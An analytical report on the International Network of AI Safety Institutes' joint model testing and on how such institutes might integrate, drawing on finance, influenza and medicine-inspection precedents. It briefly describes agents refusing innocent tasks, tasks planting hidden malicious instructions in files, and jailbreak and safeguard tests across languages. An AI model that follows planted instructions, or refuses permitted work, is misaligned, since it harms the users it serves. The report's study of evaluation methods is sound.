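The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024 to give the Network something concrete to discuss at its first meeting. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), their technical staff met every week. The institutes chose Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the numerical values that determine its behaviour. They tested it on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in fourteen languages, using the testing tools Moonshot and Inspect. They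 knew the first two tests were probably too easy for current models, but they were studying the process of testing together.

On the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but Singapore's score was 89.9 per cent and the American score was 96.4. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes for the gap. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The British score was 94.8.

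If the two original scores had come from different models, a reader would probably have concluded that one model was better at mathematics. Singapore might have noticed the problem on its own by comparing its score with the developer's, but it would have had no second set of logs to check for the cause.

The reading test produced a larger gap, which debugging could not remove. The American team scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. The gap came from different amounts of elicitation. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their prompts, whereas the other two teams had given it basic instructions. The members concluded that the right amount of elicitation depends on the purpose of the test.

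Only the American team ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have hurt its performance in the other languages. In discussing the results, members suggested working with native speakers to make such tests fairer.

### Ten languages and an AI judge

All three pilot tests had reference answers, so software could grade them. The second exercise examined whether models' safeguards hold in different languages, which meant each response had to be judged individually. The participants had another AI model, known as a judge, assess the responses first, followed by people who spoke the language. If they disagreed, the human verdict counted.

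*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work, ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote the guide for the human annotators. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts. A full set contained 699 prompts, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Adan and colleagues report that UK AISI also led a cybersecurity strand in this exercise.

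On average, one model gave acceptable responses 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by up to about 10 to 15 per cent. But against jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable response only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. Privacy was an exception, as both models protected it less well in English than in other languages.

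The judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5 per cent of responses in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese (18.9 per cent), followed by Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). In the most common type of disagreement, the response began with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. For example, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of another man's hair. The model advised him to consult a professional but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted this response, but the annotator rejected it.

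In some languages this disagreement was as large as the safety gap the exercise was trying to measure. An institute that relied on the judge alone could have reported a difference between languages that was only a grading error, or missed a real one. Few institutes have enough native speakers to check ten languages themselves, which is a strong reason for joint work.

The Canadian institute criticised the set-up in its part of the report. Its staff had translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was supposed to be an improper request involving the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. The institute urged the others to consider regional context when they wrote prompts. A team that knew only the language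 or only the law would probably have missed this problem.

Vij and colleagues describe their findings as indicative. The results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had only a few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

### Agents that leak data and agents that hack

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members tested AI agents in two strands in July 2025. Not every participant needed a large team of its own. Australia, for example, drew on researchers from CSIRO's Data61, a university institute and three other organisations, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

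Singapore led the strand on data leakage and fraud. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were open requests for help with a crime. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file with hidden malicious instructions. In a third group, nobody intended harm, but the agent could cause it through carelessness, for example by posting a list of prepared tweets when one contained a password. France and Kenya contributed new tasks and tools. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's grading in English, and France and Korea ran variations of their own.

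The larger agent, a closed-weight model, passed 46 per cent of tasks on average, and the smaller open-weight one passed 23 per cent. These rates are much lower than in the multilingual exercise, but not every failure involved dangerous behaviour. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not work the tools, and about 30 per cent of innocent tasks in English failed because of such problems in execution. The overall pass rate was three points lower in Hindi than in English, but the sample was small and the gap could easily be due to chance.

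Canada's analysis of the Farsi results showed that a pass rate can be misleading. On tasks involving sensitive information, the smaller agent passed 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English, which made it look safer in Farsi. Canadian staff read the transcripts and found that agents often started a harmful task in Farsi but could not finish it because they struggled with the translated tools. The staff expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

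The participants used two AI judges this time. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, on average, one disagreed with the human annotators on about 23 per cent of tasks and the other on about 28 per cent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In most languages the judges were too lenient. In one case, both classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent.

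UK AISI led the cybersecurity strand and ran the tests with the EU AI Office and Australia, while Canada, Kenya and Korea helped to analyse the results. The tests consisted of 119 hacking exercises, which two open-weight models attempted ten times each. The models had to find a hidden string of text, so software could grade them without a judge. One model succeeded in about 68 per cent of attempts on the easier set and 11 per cent on the harder one, compared with about 57 and 8 per cent for the other.

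The teams then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect overall. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes, because the model that most often reached the limit tended to repeat itself. Seah and colleagues warn that this may not be true of more capable models. UK AISI's later warning about low-budget cyber tests suggests that this caution was justified.

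The transcripts also revealed faults in the test. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the computing environment in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one task were to open encrypt.txt, but the file was called encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A single institute could have found these faults by reading its own logs, so they are weaker evidence for the value of joint work than the pilot's conflicting scores or the Cantonese copyright question.

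The joint report still contained an error. In the detailed analysis, higher temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random) reduced Model E's success and had no effect on Model F. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI repeated the error in its summary. Dividing the analysis among institutes saved effort but may also have left nobody responsible for checking the whole report.

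### One set of scenarios in two laboratories

Korea and Singapore instead agreed on the scenarios and the main features of the test, but each built its own software to run it. According to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with each of three models, making 660 runs between them. The scenarios were ordinary office and consumer tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or processing a refund, and nobody tried to attack the agent. Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety.

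The two institutes got very different results.

| Model | Runs fully correct and safe: Singapore | Runs fully correct and safe: Korea | Correctness criteria met: Singapore | Correctness criteria met: Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39% | 8% | 85% | 73% |
| B | 14% | 3% | 68% | 59% |
| C | 2% | 0% | 34% | 7% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but Korea's figure for how often Model A would do an office task without a mistake or a leak was almost five times lower than Singapore's. Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software around the models.

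Part of the gap comes from counting only perfect runs. If a task has five independent criteria and the agent meets each one 85 per cent of the time, it completes 0.85⁵ ≈ 44 per cent of runs perfectly. At 73 per cent, the figure falls to 0.73⁵ ≈ 21 per cent. A 12-point difference on each criterion therefore becomes a difference about twice as large in the headline results. When institutes report both the per-criterion and perfect-run rates, it is easier to see whether they disagree about the agent's performance or mainly about how to score it.

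Model C also showed how an incapable agent can look safe. In the Korean runs, 82 per cent of the safety criteria never applied to it because it did not get far enough to face the risk. It met about 60 per cent of the rest, almost the same share as Model B. The institutes avoided a false comparison by reporting how many criteria had not applied.

Staff checked a tenth of the runs by hand. They disagreed with the AI judge on 6 per cent of correctness criteria in Singapore and 7 per cent in Korea, but on 18 per cent of safety criteria in both. Specific criteria, such as whether an email disclosed an API key (a password for software), seem to make grading more reliable. But judges still made mistakes about safety, such as recording a leak when an agent had accessed sensitive information but had not shared it.

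*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the full report published in June, covers 12 tasks. None of the three agents was fully correct and safe on all of them. The two institutes deliberately kept separate set-ups to learn whether the set-up affects the findings. A shared set-up would have given them a single figure for each model and no indication of how much it depended on the set-up.

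### What a joint test needs

A joint test needs a lead institute to choose the tasks, run or organise the main tests and settle disputes. The lead does most of the work but also makes most of the decisions. Singapore led the multilingual exercise and shared the role with UK AISI in the agent exercise.

The participants need a common protocol that fixes the settings in advance, down to how software extracts answers. Otherwise they may discover differences only after testing, as happened in the pilot. The protocol should also specify what may vary. In the cybersecurity strand, the teams first ran the same baseline and then each changed different settings, so they could attribute a change in the score to one cause.

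Human annotators need a guide that covers borderline cases. They might disagree, for example, about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. In the multilingual exercise, discussions among annotators led the institutes to add a label for responses that were neither acceptable nor unacceptable. For the agent exercise, Singapore kept the AI judges' verdicts separate from the annotation sheets so that the verdicts would not influence the annotators. Participants had suggested this change after the previous round.

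The institutes also have to agree on what to publish. They withheld which model got which score to avoid ranking companies. This may have made it easier for governments to take part, but it makes the results less useful to anyone choosing a model. The institutes wrote the sections on their own languages, so Canada could criticise the set-up without delaying the report. Other joint tests could handle disagreements in the same way.

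The participants have not said what resources the joint tests required, but the published figures give some idea. The multilingual report names 46 contributors and the agent report 70. For the agent exercise, the participants had to translate about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. Two agents then each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, and people had to grade the 2,808 resulting records. At an assumed ten minutes each, grading would take 468 hours, or about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. The Korea–Singapore report has eight authors, and the institutes checked only 66 of their 660 first-round runs by hand. A small test between two institutes can therefore be a way to study a method with little staff time, although it cannot cover nine languages.

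### Models that every participant may use

A joint test also needs a model that every participant may use. Open-weight models suit this well because each institute can run an identical copy, keep it unchanged for later tests and share its logs without asking the developer. With a closed model, the developer may change or withdraw the version that the institutes tested.

Testing open-weight models was probably a practical choice, but it limited what the Network could learn. The strongest new models are usually closed, and none of the published exercises is known to have included an unreleased model. The exercises gave members without early access better methods, but no early warning about a new system.

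The American and British institutes had already worked together on unreleased models in late 2024, when they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published their findings together. The developers had to trust only two institutes, both of which already had agreements with them, whereas a test by the whole Network would require a developer to trust all ten members.

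The Network could test stronger models without solving this problem. The agent exercise included a closed-weight model, so joint testing does not require open weights. Members could agree on a protocol in advance and test a leading model as soon as it went on sale in all their countries. They would be too late to influence the release, but they could find weaknesses in languages that the developer and the best-connected institutes had not tested.

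### Kenya's part and the charge of extraction

Adan and colleagues argue that institutes can take part in a joint test without gaining control over it. They judge each participant's position by who holds power over the test, what terms of access the participant has, whether the test is adequate for the local setting and how independent the participant is. They divide power into authority over the test's design and authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and access to models.

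| Criterion | Kenya in the multilingual exercise | Kenya in the agent exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over design | Held by others | Shared: Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, but others set the scoring |
| Authority over infrastructure | Held by others | Held by others |
| Access | Through Singapore, for the length of the exercise | Through the lead; no record of any right to renew it |
| Adequacy | Rigorous, but others had defined the harms | Included local risks, but the AI judges were unreliable in Kiswahili |
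| Independence | None on record | Minimal |

They call both cases "extractive collaboration", meaning that one side contributes labour, data or limited ideas while others control the infrastructure and at least part of the design. In the multilingual exercise, Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis of them. They did not choose the models or the measures, and there is no record that they ran a model. In the agent exercise, Kenya was one of four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the design, and the only one of the four that did not run a model.

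National income does not fully explain the pattern, since Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running a model in any of the exercises. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only from public documents, which may leave out some of what participants did. They also cannot tell whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles or had to accept them.

The participants describe the same arrangement more favourably. Seah and colleagues say they divided parts of the analysis to use resources efficiently, and present the exercise as showing the benefits of international collaboration. Kenyan staff co-wrote both reports. But institutes are unlikely to complain about their partners in a joint report, so its favourable tone is weak evidence that everyone was happy with their role.

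The history of the exercises provides better evidence that taking part can build capacity. Kenya moved from grading responses to writing tasks in about five months. Korea only translated, graded and analysed in the multilingual exercise, but it ran its own variations in the agent exercise and then built a complete testing system for its work with Singapore. But Korea has far more money than Kenya and might have made the same progress without the Network.

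The word "extractive" also suggests that others took something valuable away, which does not fit the multilingual exercise well. Singapore put the prompts in a public repository and anyone can download both models, so Kenya could repeat the Kiswahili tests without permission if it had enough computing power. Adan and colleagues could reply that the right to repeat a test is of little use to an institute that cannot run it.

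They also observe that the AI judges in the agent exercise performed worst in the languages of participants with the least control. The multilingual exercise does not show this pattern. Its judge was least reliable in Japanese, although Japan helped to lead the exercise. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5 per cent disagreement. A judge's quality in a given language probably depends on more than who runs the test.

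The evidence for unequal control is strong, even if the label is too harsh. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant should lead at least one category of harm or group of tasks, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models and computing power. They also propose that institutes should be free to publish separately and to keep using the material they helped make. These changes would make a test more expensive and harder to manage, but could also improve it. If Kenya had run its own fraud tasks alongside Singapore, the two institutes could have compared their results and might have found faults that a single run could not reveal.

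## Formal integration and its record in other fields

Formal integration is a longer commitment than a joint test, in which institutes can share control without creating anything permanent. Proposals for the Network range from a small office that organises meetings to an international agency that inspects data centres. Other fields have decades of experience with similar arrangements.

### Six ways to integrate

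A secretariat is a permanent office that organises meetings, keeps records and follows up on decisions. In 2024 the British and American institutes did most of this work for the Network, with help from bodies such as the US State Department, according to proposals Adan and colleagues published that year. Britain now does some of it as Coordinator. A separate office could keep projects going when a member's budget or government changed. Its staff would gain some influence, because they would draft agendas and texts.

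A secure clearing house is a shared channel for exchanging evidence. It could carry encrypted messages, so that UK AISI could send the Canadian institute a method for breaking safeguards without the channel's operators being able to read it. It could also store evidence for all members to search, which would be more useful, but a single break-in might then expose all of it.

Tiered membership gives countries different rights according to their capacity or commitment, and voting lets the top tier make decisions without everyone's agreement. Members can use pooled funds to buy things that some could not afford alone, such as computing power for the smaller institutes.

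Under mutual recognition, the EU AI Office might accept a UK AISI report on a model instead of running its own tests. A single international evaluator would test models for all its members. They would all get the same result, but unlike participants in the 2024 pilot, they would have no second result to reveal an error.

The proposals do not say exactly how each design would work, so parts of the table describe the simplest workable version.

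| Design | Who decides | Who pays | What members disclose | If a member refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Members; the office carries out their decisions | Members, or the institute that hosts it | Plans and contacts | The others carry on without it |
| Clearing house | Members set the rules of access | Members, through a fee | Whatever they choose to send, or a required minimum | It may lose access to the others' evidence |
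| Tiers with voting | Core members | Mainly core members | More in the higher tiers | The others outvote it or move it to a lower tier |
| Pooled funds | Contributors | Members, by formula or voluntarily | Budgets and spending plans | The fund shrinks, and the member may lose its say |
| Mutual recognition | Each authority, after assessing the other | Each pays for its own tests | Methods, staff qualifications and full reports | The other authority goes back to testing for itself |
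| Single evaluator | A board of member governments | Members, or developers through fees | Models and details of safeguards, which developers must supply | The evaluator cannot test unless a penalty changes the member's mind |

### The proposals and what exists today

Adan and colleagues recommend three tiers of membership. Core members would be countries with established institutes. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shared, so they would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is just beginning, could join working groups and see selected material but not vote. Observers could include companies, universities, international organisations and other governments. China could be an associate, or individual Chinese institutions could be observers.

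One proposal is for a small secretariat with permanent posts for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three posts that rotate among other core members. The secretariat would support technical cooperation without becoming a separate centre of power. Standing working groups would handle lasting priorities such as incident monitoring, and temporary groups would each make one product. Temporary groups would also be a cautious way to work with companies or Chinese laboratories, since any difficulties would end with the project. Members would fund the work voluntarily at first and might later pay according to a formula based on factors such as GDP.

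Adan and colleagues advise against giving the whole Network early access to models. They think some members may be unable to protect this sensitive material, and that developers would rather choose which institutes to deal with. The Network also has far less influence over companies than the American and British governments have over those in their own countries.

Formal tiers would have a political downside. Kenya joined as a full member without an established institute, so under these criteria it would probably lose rights it already has. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that some countries might be unhappy with their formal status.

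CSIS made nine recommendations before the Network's first meeting. It advised members to begin with a few achievable projects, agree on a research agenda and perhaps meet every six months. New applicants should have to show that they could contribute. Members' influence should eventually be proportional to the money, time, expertise and other resources they contributed. CSIS expected this to put the United States and Britain in the lead, and urged the United States to earn that position by investing more.

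How members measured contributions would largely determine who led. Britain would easily outvote the United States if votes followed the institutes' budgets, but the United States would lead if access to unreleased models counted for more. Neither government is likely to accept the measure that favours the other.

In September 2024 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, made a more ambitious proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He suggests building from the Network to an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of advanced AI. He describes five phases:

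1. Institutes evaluate a new generation of models.
2. They develop the Network and its systems for sharing data.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on safeguards.
4. Monitors check whether companies follow them, at first by reading published documents and later perhaps by remote technical means.
5. Auditors begin trial inspections of data centres.

A separate agreement would penalise refusal by barring countries without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced AI chips. Belfield compares this with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. He expects the whole process to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA's early rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. He also discusses an alternative modelled on civil aviation, in which the international body would certify each country's system instead of inspecting companies.

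Critics of the nuclear comparison object that governments do not agree on the risks of AI and that software is harder to control than uranium. Belfield replies that evaluations can provide evidence about the risks, and that training the largest models requires huge, visible data centres. The second reply depends on his assumption that progress will continue to require much more computing power. It is also weaker for finished models, because a thief could copy them. The plan also relies on national regulation, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the American executive order that Belfield cites.

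The institutes have made progress on the first two phases. They evaluate new models, and the Network has run joint tests, agreed on its first guide and met roughly as often as CSIS recommended. UK AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting does not mention a secretariat, tiers, a common fund or a clearing house, and the members have not announced any of these. The institutes also have no mutual recognition or common evaluator.

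### Financial intelligence units

Financial intelligence units are national agencies that analyse reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other businesses and pass the results to investigators. The Egmont Group, an organisation of these units, runs the system through which they exchange information securely, although Adan and colleagues credit this exchange to the Financial Action Task Force. The Task Force sets international standards against money laundering, including the definition of a financial intelligence unit that the Egmont Group uses.

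Thirteen financial intelligence units founded the Egmont Group in Brussels in 1995 as an informal network, according to its *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026). They exchanged information over a secure channel, the Egmont Secure Web, for ten years after its launch in 1997 before they adopted a charter and set up a secretariat in 2007. The American unit, FinCEN, once ran the channel for the others, but the group launched a new version in 2023 and now manages it itself.

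By 2025 the group had 182 members. In 2024 members sent one another 22,625 requests for information and sent 106,736 unrequested disclosures to foreign units and other authorities. These figures show that members use the system heavily, but they don't measure how many crimes it helped to solve.

In its current charter, the Egmont Group (2025) describes the rules as binding on all members, although the heads of the units, not their governments, adopted them. A unit can use another's information for its own analysis but needs the sender's consent to pass it on or use it for any other purpose. This is stricter than the AI memorandum between Australia and Canada, under which a recipient is only expected to try to give reasonable notice.

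The heads of the Egmont Group's units decide by consensus, but the chair can rule that the group has dealt with an objection, so one member cannot block a decision indefinitely. Every member pays a base fee plus an amount that depends on GDP and GDP per person. The group does not accept voluntary contributions from companies. A similar rule would help protect an AI secretariat from the suspicion that developers were funding it.

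If a unit breaks the rules, the group offers help first but can suspend or expel it. The chair can also cut off a unit's access to the Secure Web if it poses a security threat. But the charter requires units to be able to decide for themselves which requests to answer and how, so they do not have to answer every one. This protects them from political interference. In 2025 the group made its independence requirements more detailed and gave existing members until November 2028 to comply.

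Even with this degree of integration, national laws and differences between the units still limit what some of them can exchange, according to the charter. Members also still make separate agreements, and the group recorded 47 new memoranda at its 2025 annual meeting.

### Influenza samples

Influenza viruses change constantly, so the World Health Organization (WHO) depends on national laboratories for fresh samples. Its network studies the samples, tracks new strains and supplies suitable viruses to vaccine makers. Before 2007, countries generally sent samples without a guarantee of receiving vaccines in return.

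Early that year Indonesia, one of the countries worst affected by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending samples. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, and it feared that Indonesians could not afford vaccines in a pandemic. WHO could not compel Indonesia to cooperate. Other countries lost access to evidence about a virus that also threatened them, and negotiations over new terms lasted four years.

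In May 2011 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It asks countries to quickly send samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential to WHO's laboratory network. Vaccine makers that receive this material sign contracts with WHO, in which they can, for example, promise to donate at least 10 per cent of the pandemic vaccine they produce. Companies that use the network also make annual payments, which are meant to cover half its running costs. The contracts bind the companies, although the framework itself is not a treaty.

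The framework gave countries an agreed basis for sharing samples and funded preparation, but no influenza pandemic has yet tested the vaccine promises. Its contracts also depend on control over physical samples, but companies can increasingly work from a virus's genetic sequence instead. Evidence about AI models is more like the sequence than the sample, because a recipient can easily copy it.

### Medicine factory inspections

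Italian and American inspectors might both visit a factory in Italy that exports medicines to the United States, and check much the same things. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 to end this duplication. They never completed the necessary checks on each other's systems, so the part on medicine factories did not take full effect.

A 2012 law allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to rely on inspections by foreign authorities that it judged capable. In 2014 its staff began to observe European audits of national inspectorates. The US and the EU revised their agreement in 2017, and that November the FDA started to rely on the inspectorates of eight EU countries. It recognised the last of the 28 member countries in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement.

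Inspectors can now skip many duplicate visits and spend the time on factories that carry more risk. Each side can still inspect a factory itself, and the agreement does not cover every product. It applies only to inspections, so each side still decides whether to approve a medicine. AI safety institutes could similarly accept a partner's measurement of a model but decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

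If each of the Network's ten members assessed the other nine, they would have to carry out 90 assessments, which would be a large burden. A common assessor would have to do only ten, but members would first have to agree to trust its judgement. Mutual recognition among many countries may therefore require a central body, even though each country continues to do its own testing.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

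The table compares four conditions that helped these arrangements to work.

| Condition | Financial intelligence | Influenza samples | Medicine inspections | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled methods | Familiar financial records | Established laboratory methods | Detailed manufacturing rules | Only for simpler automated tests |
| Comparable legal powers | Common core powers | Less important, because contracts bind companies | Yes, confirmed by assessment | No |
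| Stable object | Past transactions | Samples that laboratories can store | Factories, with repeat visits | Partly, for open-weight models |
| Reciprocal benefit | Units both ask and answer | Added in 2011 | Both sides make and import medicines | Limited by unequal access |

Mutual recognition requires settled methods, because an authority has to believe that its own staff would have reached much the same result. AI evaluators can get similar results on simple tests, as they did with the corrected mathematics scores in the 2024 pilot. But Korea and Singapore got very different results when they tested the same agents on the same office scenarios. Institutes could begin by recognising each other's simple tests, but this would save them little work, since those tests are usually the easiest to repeat.

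A clearing house needs less agreement on methods, because partners can exchange conflicting results and investigate why they differ, if they also share enough detail about how they ran their tests.

Legal powers are a more serious difficulty, because the EU AI Office is a regulator and the other members are not. Financial intelligence units also have different powers. Of the 139 that answered an Egmont survey in 2025, 70 supervised the businesses that report to them and 58 could freeze assets. They still exchange information, partly because a recipient needs the sender's consent to use it for anything beyond its own analysis. A similar rule could reassure an institute that wants to send the EU AI Office a finding without starting an investigation.

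The rule would not solve the problem of access, however. The law requires banks to report suspicious transactions, so they cannot punish a financial intelligence unit for sharing information by withholding the next report. AI developers, by contrast, can refuse an institute access to their next model. Financial intelligence units also have more formal protection from their own governments, whereas the Trump administration was able to stop US CAISI from publishing its assessments.

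AI models are also less stable than the subjects of checks in other fields. A past bank transfer will not change, and a factory usually changes slowly enough for an inspection to remain useful for some time, but a developer can alter a model's safeguards overnight. Even if the model stays the same, better elicitation can reveal abilities that an earlier test missed. Institutes that recognised each other's results would need to name the exact version and settings tested, and probably set an expiry date.

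Benefits are less reciprocal in AI because a few institutes have most of the access. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute published its findings within six days of the model's announcement, so other countries benefited without having to give anything in return. They would have a weaker claim to findings it kept private.

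The influenza framework suggests that less powerful members can secure reciprocity if they control something the others need, as Indonesia did with its virus samples. Smaller AI safety institutes can contribute native speakers, local knowledge and tests of harms that larger institutes overlook. In return, they could ask for warnings about unreleased models that affect their countries. However, developers do not need these contributions as much as vaccine makers needed the viruses. The institutes' best leverage may be testing that developers value, such as UK AISI's work on vulnerabilities. An institute could offer this testing on condition that the developer let it send short warnings to the rest of the Network.

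## When light-touch sharing is enough

Some tasks need no common body. If UK AISI finds a flaw in a widely used model and tells the Canadian institute, Canada can warn its own hospitals without a treaty or a secretariat. Light-touch communication is enough for a piece of evidence if five premises hold:

1. The evidence is useful to a receiver that acts alone.
2. The receiver can interpret and check it.
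3. The sender has little reason to distort or withhold it.
4. The sender can make disclosure safe by removing details or waiting.
5. Integration would now cost more than it gains.

Two institutes might need only an email for one finding but a joint test for another. In 2024, Adan and colleagues thought institutes could share much of their information informally or through bilateral agreements, though they also wanted the Network to explore more formal channels.

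### Evidence a receiver can use alone

Evidence is useful if it could change what the receiver does. A warning about a flaw in hospital software is useful in this sense because one country can repair its own hospitals' systems whether or not others do.

Some dangers cannot be removed by one country acting alone. Suppose an institute learns that a new model can help people disguise an order for dangerous DNA as a harmless one. It tells its government, which makes domestic DNA manufacturers check orders more carefully. The danger remains, even though the evidence was accurate and the government acted on it, because buyers with bad intentions can then order from a country with weaker checks.

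Here the institutes need coordination. They could agree on a common test for the software that screens orders, and their governments could require manufacturers to pass it. If a country could attract business by keeping its checks weak, a voluntary agreement might not last, and governments would need a binding one. A common reporting format does not have this problem, because no institute gains by abandoning it.

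### Interpreting and checking a result

The easiest way for a receiver to check a result is to repeat the test, which requires the model, the tasks, computing power and people who can use them. In their 2026 study of who controls evaluations, Adan and colleagues treat the ability to run and repeat tests as one of three requirements for independent evaluation. The other two are freedom for evaluators to choose their methods and report their findings without undue influence from developers or infrastructure suppliers, and an institution that lasts long enough to keep testing.

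Many evaluators lack at least one of these. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled a test's design but not the resources were at most partially independent. AfroBench, for example, tests models in 64 African languages, but its team relied on time-limited computing credits from two providers. An institute in that position could lose the ability to check a partner's results when its credits expire.

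Light-touch sharing is not enough if the model is unreleased and only the institute sending the results has access to it. If the receiving institute can't tell what a score means, coordination on a reporting format will help. If it doubts the score itself, it needs joint work, such as a test that staff from both institutes run on the sender's computers.

Technology may eventually let an institute check more of a partner's work without joining it. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) discuss research on audits whose reported results outsiders could verify. They also mention early evidence that evaluators can test a model in a secure environment without exposing the test data.

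### What a second test adds

A receiving institute that can test a model must choose between copying the sender's method and using its own. The following calculation uses invented figures to show the value of using an independent method.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability. A test detects the capability in 80 per cent of those models and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of harmless ones. A single test therefore gives a positive result for 80 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones, so a model that tests positive has about a 47 per cent chance (80 ÷ 170) of being dangerous.

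| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Two positives from independent tests | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Two positives, if the second test copies the first half the time | 72 | 49.5 | 59% |
| Two positives from tests that share every error | 80 | 90 | 47% |

An independent second test removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but keeps four-fifths of the correct warnings. If the tests share every error, the second result adds no information, even if many institutes endorse it. Partial dependence also greatly weakens the evidence. If the second test merely reproduces the first result half the time, two positives raise the chance that the warning is correct to only 59 per cent.

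Shared errors also make dangerous models easier to miss. Two independent tests would both miss 4 of the 100 dangerous models, while two tests that make the same errors would miss 20. But if institutes investigate every model that fails either test, they would investigate 171 harmless models with independent tests, compared with 90 when the tests share errors.

Real tests are never fully independent. Institutes use many of the same public benchmarks, and their AI judges may make similar mistakes. Sharing too early can also reduce independence, because an institute that already knows its partner's result may look for faults in its own test only when the results differ. Institutes could avoid this by recording their results before exchanging them.

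An independent second test loses much of its value if nobody can interpret the result. Suppose institute A does not know what institute B means by "dangerous". B's false-alarm rate could be 10 or 50 per cent, with equal probability, so A has to assume an average of 30 per cent. Both tests would then flag 64 dangerous models and 27 harmless ones. Because B had not explained its test, the chance of danger would be about 70 per cent instead of 88. If B's label was so vague that harmless and dangerous models were equally likely to receive it, the figure would fall back to 47 per cent.

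Incomparable results are an even bigger problem for a government that wants to know which of two models is more dangerous. If A has tested one and B the other by different methods, the government may be unable to tell. Institutes can get most of both benefits by agreeing on the question, the definition of success and what to report, then building and running their tests separately. Korea and Singapore did much of this in their test of office agents, and the gap between their results showed how much the set-up mattered.

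### Monoculture and lock-in

Even institutes that only share information can end up relying on one method. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" in which institutes avoid all duplication and depend on the same few ideas. She argues that in a young field, several institutes should scrutinise some of the same results and methods.

She also describes lock-in, where a strategy or research agenda becomes harder to correct once an institute has shared it with several others. If ten institutes have built their work on the same test and each needs two staff-months to replace it, the correction takes 20 staff-months in total. Each institute may also wait for the others to switch first, because if it changed alone, its results could no longer be compared with theirs.

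These dangers conflict with her own classification of information. She recommends sharing evaluation software and research agendas by default because a leak would do little harm, whereas a leaked transcript may help an attacker. But software and agendas are also the materials most likely to lead institutes to test the same things in the same way, so sharing them can reduce the number of independent checks. If a popular piece of evaluation software has a faulty grader, it may mislead every institute that uses it.

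In every one of the Network's joint tests, according to Adan and colleagues, the lead institutes also built the tools for analysing results. When AI judges made mistakes in languages such as Kiswahili, the people best placed to notice had the least control over those tools. This could have made the errors harder to correct, though Adan and colleagues do not claim that it caused them.

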